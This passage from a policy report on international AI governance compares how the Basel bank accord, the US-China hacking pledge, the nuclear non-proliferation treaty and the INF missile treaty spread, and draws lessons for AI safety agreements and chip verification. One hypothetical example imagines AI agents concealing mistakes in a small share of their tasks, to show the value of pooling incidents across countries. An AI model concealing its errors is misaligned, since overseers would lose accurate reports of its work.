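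The panel worked much faster once it was set up. It published its study of the Hugging Face incident in about two months, partly because governments did not have to approve the text, as with the International AI Safety Report. The strongest reply to the critics is that universal bodies can supply shared evidence even when their members agree on no rules. Chatham House itself argues that international agreements first need a shared assessment of the risks. A government that distrusts American companies and British testers may find it harder to dismiss a panel with Chinese, Russian, Indian and African members.

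The International AI Safety Report had already given governments a common account of AI's risks in 2025, so the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, claimed too much when he said, according to the United Nations, that the UN panel's preliminary report put the uneven effects of AI into "a shared scientific language for the first time". The panel's advantage is its standing with all 193 UN members, but no government is yet known to have changed a policy because of its work.

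The panel could contribute most by collecting incidents because, as it points out, no single company or country sees enough of them to notice every pattern. If AI agents conceal a mistake in one of every 10,000 tasks, and officials in 50 countries each check 10,000 tasks, each country will find about one case and may treat it as a fluke. If the countries pool their cases, they will have about 50, enough to start looking for a cause.

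That works only if countries can report what they find. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If the same were true of the 50 countries, the panel would hear of fewer than 15 cases. The European Union already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office, but the panel has no right to see those reports.

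## Two-country agreements that did and did not spread in other fields

No agreement on frontier AI is old enough to show what becomes of such agreements over ten or twenty years, so this section looks at older cases from banking, cyber security and arms control. In each of the four cases below, two governments agreed on a text and then wanted others to follow. Other countries did so on bank capital, commercial hacking and nuclear weapons, though for very different reasons, but none did on intermediate-range missiles.

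### Bank capital and the threat to market access

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but more expensive to run. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein, 1989) compares two banks that each hold 100 dollars in assets and whose shareholders expect a 50 per cent return. The bank with 5 dollars of capital has to earn 2.50 dollars on its assets, while the bank with 2.50 dollars of capital has to earn only 1.25 dollars, so it can charge its customers less. If a government tightens its rules alone, its banks therefore lose business to foreign banks.

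American regulators ran into this problem when they proposed stricter rules in January 1986. *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (Lichtenstein, 1988) recounts their banks' complaint that foreign competitors would escape the rules. The American banks worried most about Japanese banks, which held very little capital and whose share of international bank assets rose from 23 per cent in 1984 to 38 per cent in 1988. Japan's finance ministry had asked its banks to hold capital equal to 4 per cent of total assets, but in March 1987 none of the 13 big city banks held that much, and the ministry had no power to punish them.

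Bank supervisors from twelve rich countries had been comparing capital rules for years at regular meetings in Basel, Switzerland. Progress was slow, so American officials turned to the Bank of England. On 8 January 1987, after about three months of talks, the two sides announced a common way of measuring capital. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England acknowledged that the proposal drew on the work in Basel and hoped that others, "notably Japan", would follow.

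The American agencies involved in the proposal, the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board (1987), noted that the two countries had not yet set a minimum. According to Lichtenstein, the agencies then put off final action until more countries joined. A British minister said that talks with supervisors in Europe and Japan were under way but that it was too early to predict the next steps (UK Parliament, *International banking supervision*).

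Japanese bankers nevertheless took the proposal seriously. The two governments intended to apply a common minimum to all banks in both countries, and the Japanese feared that banks below it would lose access to London and New York. By 1988 Japanese banks had about 24 per cent of the British market by assets, so leaving it would have been hard.

Japanese banks wanted to count as capital the unrealised gains on shares they had bought long ago at low prices. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve Board's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) had excluded such gains from "primary capital", the category that mattered most. But Japan was too large to leave out, so American, British and Japanese regulators bargained. In September 1987 they agreed that Japanese banks could count 45 per cent of their gains, roughly what the banks would keep after tax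 if they sold the shares. The twelve countries on the Basel Committee published joint proposals that December and the final Basel Accord in July 1988.

Under the accord, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight for its risk and must hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of the total. Anyone with the bank's accounts can repeat the calculation. For example, a bank might have 20 million dollars in government bonds from rich countries (weighted at 0 per cent), 40 million in mortgages (50 per cent) and 40 million in company loans (100 per cent). Its risk-weighted assets would be 60 million, so it would need at least 4.8 million in capital.

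*History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, reports that virtually all countries with active international banks introduced the Basel accord. The researcher Bryce Quillin counts more than 100 countries by the late 1990s, and stresses that there was no enforcement mechanism and no systematic campaign to promote the standard. The claim about promotion is slightly overstated, because the committee presented the accord to supervisors from about 100 countries at a conference in Tokyo in 1988.

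BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and its Membership* cites a statement of September 1993 that all banks with substantial international business in the G10 countries met the minimum. But Japan's accounting rules let banks delay admitting bad loans. The concession on unrealised gains, which had helped bring Japan in, also weakened the standard by making Japanese banks' capital depend on the stock market. Tokyo's main share index fell from nearly 40,000 at the end of 1989 to around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. According to an estimate from 1991, eleven large Japanese banks would have an average capital ratio of 8.4 per cent with the index at 24,500, but 7.4 per cent at 18,500.

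### Who gained from the Basel Accord

Kapstein attributes the accord to market pressure, shared knowledge among regulators, and leadership by the United States and Britain. All the governments wanted safer banks, but each was tempted to loosen its own rules to attract business. The United States and Britain, which had the leading financial centres, ended the deadlock.

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that everybody gained. They argue that American policymakers proposed international rules to solve a political problem at home and to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other governments agreed only after the United States had used its power over financial markets to rule out the status quo.

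The American banks' complaints and the threat to market access fit this account well, but other evidence fits it less well. Japan's finance ministry had tried for years to make its banks hold more capital, and the banks had defeated each attempt, so the ministry had its own reasons to welcome foreign pressure. Quillin adds that Japan had considerable influence on the final text and that investors at the time saw the accord as a victory for Japanese banks. This counts against the claim that the accord transferred income, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because the Americans may have tried to shift costs and failed.

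Both accounts give powerful financial centres a decisive role. Japan's bankers joined largely because staying out had become dangerous, whether or not they thought the standard was wise. Of the four mechanisms of diffusion, this is closest to coercion, though Japanese regulators had also learned about risk weights from their colleagues in Basel.

### The pledge against commercial hacking

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans to benefit Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with such thefts. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets, and by late August the press was reporting that his administration might soon impose them on Chinese firms.

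Before his visit to Washington in September 2015, President Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate. On 25 September, he and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial advantage of its companies. They also set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, such as trying to read the other side's military secrets.

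Britain and China made almost the same promise on 22 October, during Xi's state visit to London. On 16 November, 52 days after the Washington announcement, G20 leaders meeting in Turkey affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft. China made similar promises to Australia and Canada in 2017.

Few international norms have spread so quickly, and the similar wording makes the link easy to trace. But China was a party to each of the two-country versions, much as Britain is to most agreements between AI safety institutes, and the United States helped negotiate the G20 text. By their own account, most other G20 governments gave up little by promising not to steal commercial secrets, since they already denied doing so. And once China had promised not to steal from American companies, its other trading partners had good reason to ask for the same protection.

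The best-known measurement of what changed is *Red Line Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for the Chinese state. The number of break-ins it counted fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

FireEye thought the fall in break-ins had several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening his control over them, which probably reduced hacking by officers for private profit. American indictments and public reports had also made the thefts more embarrassing. On this reading, earlier pressure partly caused both the pledge and the fall in break-ins.

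Some of the fall may not have been real, because a security company detects only some break-ins. If hackers broke into 100 businesses in each of two periods, and the security company detected 60 per cent of the break-ins in the first but only 10 per cent in the second because the hackers had become more careful, its count would drop from 60 to 10 even though the number of break-ins had not changed. FireEye did notice that the remaining attacks were more focused and harder to detect.

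Accusations that China had broken the pledge began almost immediately. In October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers linked to China had tried to break into the systems of American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the pledge. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against firms that manage other companies' computer systems. Britain then accused China of breaking both its 2015 promise to Britain and the G20 commitment. China denied the accusations.

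Breaches are hard to prove because the pledge depends on intent. A stolen jet engine design could help an air force or an airliner manufacturer, and only the second use would break the pledge. The two governments had not agreed on anyone to investigate suspected breaches and rule on them.

The text therefore spread much more successfully than the restraint it described. Chinese commercial hacking probably fell for a while, but the threat of sanctions may have mattered more than the pledge. By late 2018 the United States and China were in a trade war, and Beijing may have worried less about one more American penalty, though this is conjecture.

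### What other states obtained before signing the nuclear treaty

By the mid-1960s five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American and Soviet officials feared that many more would follow. The two governments jointly chaired an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. On 24 August 1967 they gave the committee separate but identical drafts of a treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons.

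The drafts placed a heavy demand on states without nuclear weapons, which would promise never to acquire them while states that already had them could keep them. The two governments left the article on inspections blank because they could not yet agree on who should inspect West Germany and its neighbours.

Other governments spent the next ten months improving the terms. By the time the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, they had obtained several things:

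- A stronger promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as power stations.
- A legal obligation on all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, which the August drafts had mentioned only in the preamble.
- A term of 25 years, after which members would vote on how long to extend the treaty, and conferences every five years to review how it was working.
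- A United Nations Security Council resolution, separate from the treaty, about help for states threatened with nuclear attack.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Nearly every country has joined, including France and China in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

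Verification mattered because a country's decision to go without nuclear weapons depends heavily on what its neighbours do. Giving up the option is risky for a government that can't tell whether a rival is secretly building a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the International Atomic Energy Agency responsible for checking that states without nuclear weapons did not divert nuclear material from civilian use.

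Inspectors do this partly by bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should then have 105. If inspectors find 97, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. The gap might be a measurement error, but the government has to explain it.

West Germany, Italy and Japan feared that inspectors would interfere with their nuclear industries or reveal trade secrets while their American and British competitors went uninspected. To address this, the United States and Britain offered to accept inspections of their own civilian plants. The treaty also allowed groups of states to negotiate inspection terms together, so Euratom, the European nuclear body, could keep a role in checking its members. Even with these concessions, the states with the most advanced industries accepted the treaty only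 after years of further work on inspections. West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

The checks had a serious gap because inspectors mostly looked at the material that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gave inspectors wider access, but each state could decide whether to accept it.

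The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was never purely a two-country agreement. The UN General Assembly had called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the other members of the Geneva committee changed the American and Soviet drafts considerably. Many signatories also had no realistic prospect of building a bomb or relied on American protection, so wide membership does not prove that the treaty stopped them from building one.

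### The missile treaty that nobody joined

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

Twenty years later Russia was unhappy that countries near its borders were building the missiles it had given up. President Vladimir Putin warned in October 2007 that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless it became global. Later that month the United States and Russia invited all countries, in a joint statement at the United Nations, to take on the same obligations. In February 2008 Russia offered an outline of a wider treaty. No other country accepted the invitation.

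Joining would have required countries such as China, India, Pakistan and Iran to scrap weapons central to their defence. China would have lost most of its land-based missiles. The United States and Russia had given up far less of their total strength, because they kept their long-range missiles and the shorter-range ones launched from ships and aircraft.

Washington and Moscow also had nothing to offer in return. In 1987 each had agreed to give up its own missiles in exchange for the elimination of the other's. By 2007 those missiles were gone, so a country that joined would have given up its own without receiving anything new. Washington and Moscow proposed no security guarantee, trade benefit or cut in their other weapons.

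Countries without such missiles could have joined at no military cost, but the treaty had no provision for new members and there was no finished text to sign. It would also have needed a new system of inspections, because the original arrangement, designed for two countries, had expired in 2001. (After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its successor states did take over its obligations, but they inherited the treaty and did not choose it afresh.)

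The treaty's failure to spread eventually damaged it. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia's violation was the official reason, but American officials also complained that China was free to build missiles that the treaty denied to the United States.

### Incentives, checks and concessions

The table compares the four cases.

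| | Incentive to join | Ability to check compliance | Concessions to latecomers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Access to London and New York, then a reputation for soundness | Good, but dependent on honest accounts | 45 per cent of unrealised gains for Japan | More than 100 countries |
| Commercial hacking | Protection for a country's own companies | Poor, because intent and authorship are disputed | None needed | Wide endorsement within weeks, uncertain compliance |
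| Nuclear weapons | Assurance about neighbours, civilian technology | Good for declared material, weak for secret plants | Extensive changes over ten months | Nearly universal |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Almost none for states that had the missiles | Excellent between the first two countries until 2001 | None | No new members by choice |

Whether compliance could be checked does not explain which agreements spread. The missile treaty had the most intrusive inspections of the four, but no other countries joined it, while the hacking pledge had no inspections and spread to the whole G20 in less than two months. The nuclear treaty is partly an exception, because some industrial countries would not ratify it until they had settled how inspections would work. Inspections mattered more afterwards, for establishing what an agreement had achieved. Inspectors could confirm that the missiles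 were gone, but nobody can say with confidence how far commercial hacking fell.

Whether an agreement spreads depends more on what a newcomer gains compared with what it has to give up. Japanese banks risked losing their best markets if Japan stayed out. Most signatories of the nuclear treaty gave up the option of building weapons they did not have, and got something in return. Joining the missile treaty would have meant destroying weapons that states already relied on. A two-country agreement may therefore be most likely to spread before other countries have built what it forbids.

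Concessions helped agreements spread when the founders needed something from the newcomers. A bank capital standard without Japan would have left out banks with more than a third of international assets, so the founders accepted a weaker standard to include it. The nuclear powers made a similar concession by accepting a disarmament obligation, which other states have accused them of neglecting ever since.

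All three agreements that spread also moved quickly to a larger body where other governments could change or endorse them. The bodies in Basel and Geneva were working on the subject before the two countries reached their agreement. But a forum was not enough to make an agreement spread. The United States and Russia issued their missile invitation at the United Nations, and other countries did not join.

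### Why famous cases mislead

These four cases cannot show how often two-country agreements spread. Three of them did, but that reflects how they were chosen. People remember the Basel Accord because it succeeded, while historians have not written about the hundreds of agreements between two governments that no other countries followed.

Studying only the agreements that spread can also make a condition look more reliable than it is. Suppose governments signed 100 two-country agreements, 20 of which gave outsiders a strong incentive to join. Eight of those 20 spread, as did 2 of the other 80. Someone who studied only the 10 that spread would find a strong incentive in 8 of them and might conclude that incentives nearly always work. Incentives would have helped a great deal in this example, raising the share of agreements that spread from 2.5 to 40 per cent, but 12 of the 20 agreements that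 had them would still not have spread.

The missile treaty is only a weak check on this error, because it is a single failure and it lacked concessions and a text open to new members as well as an incentive. Comparing it with the successes therefore cannot show which of these was decisive. The United States was also a founder in all four cases, and its economic and military power may explain some of the apparent effect of good design.

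A different choice of cases would also have changed the conclusion. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. From 1986 the Soviet Union made similar agreements with Britain and several other Western countries. No country had to disarm or fear losing access to a market. This suggests that a modest agreement to avoid accidents can spread one pair of countries at a time without a powerful incentive, at least among governments whose forces regularly encounter each other.

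### What AI safety agreements share with these cases

Britain and the United States made both the bank accord and the AI memorandum in the hope that other countries would follow, but the memorandum did not threaten anyone's business. A developer in a third country lost nothing if its government ignored it. Governments could create such a threat by making access to their markets or to advanced chips depend on following safety rules.

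Chips may give supplier countries more influence than nuclear supplies did. Belfield notes that each of the sensitive goods nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have fewer. But a threat to withhold chips that would persuade a small country might only encourage China to make more of its own, and the United States already restricts chip sales to China because the two are rivals. Oatley and Nabors's account of the Basel banking accord suggests that outsiders are likely to suspect a safety standard is meant to hold back competitors, and that suspicion may sometimes be correct.

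Checking compliance is harder for AI than for bank capital because model testers still lack an agreed formula. Counting chips would be more like counting plutonium. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording its owner, and using random audits to catch smuggling. He also describes sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a late answer may mean that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run. These methods could reveal a large hidden project, but not whether a declared model is safe. Copying a model's weights also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy.

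Rivals can work on verification methods before they agree on limits. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on ways to verify nuclear agreements during the Cold War. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive, and the United States wanted Soviet weapons to be secure too. An AI developer or government could share some safeguards for the same reason, without first negotiating who else must adopt them.

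Concessions are probably the condition AI agreements lack most. Countries without frontier developers want computing power, models and expertise, much as non-nuclear states wanted reactors in 1968. Supplying them carries a similar risk. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI model provided for medical research might also help someone design a pathogen. Access through a monitored service would be safer than handing over the weights, but a government that wants independence may not consider such access much of a concession.

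Most countries should currently find it easier to join an agreement because they have no frontier models to give up. This is much less true of China, where companies already build advanced models and publish many of them. If middle powers build their own frontier models before the United States and China agree on any limits, joining would mean giving up something they already have, much as joining the missile treaty would have for China in 2007.
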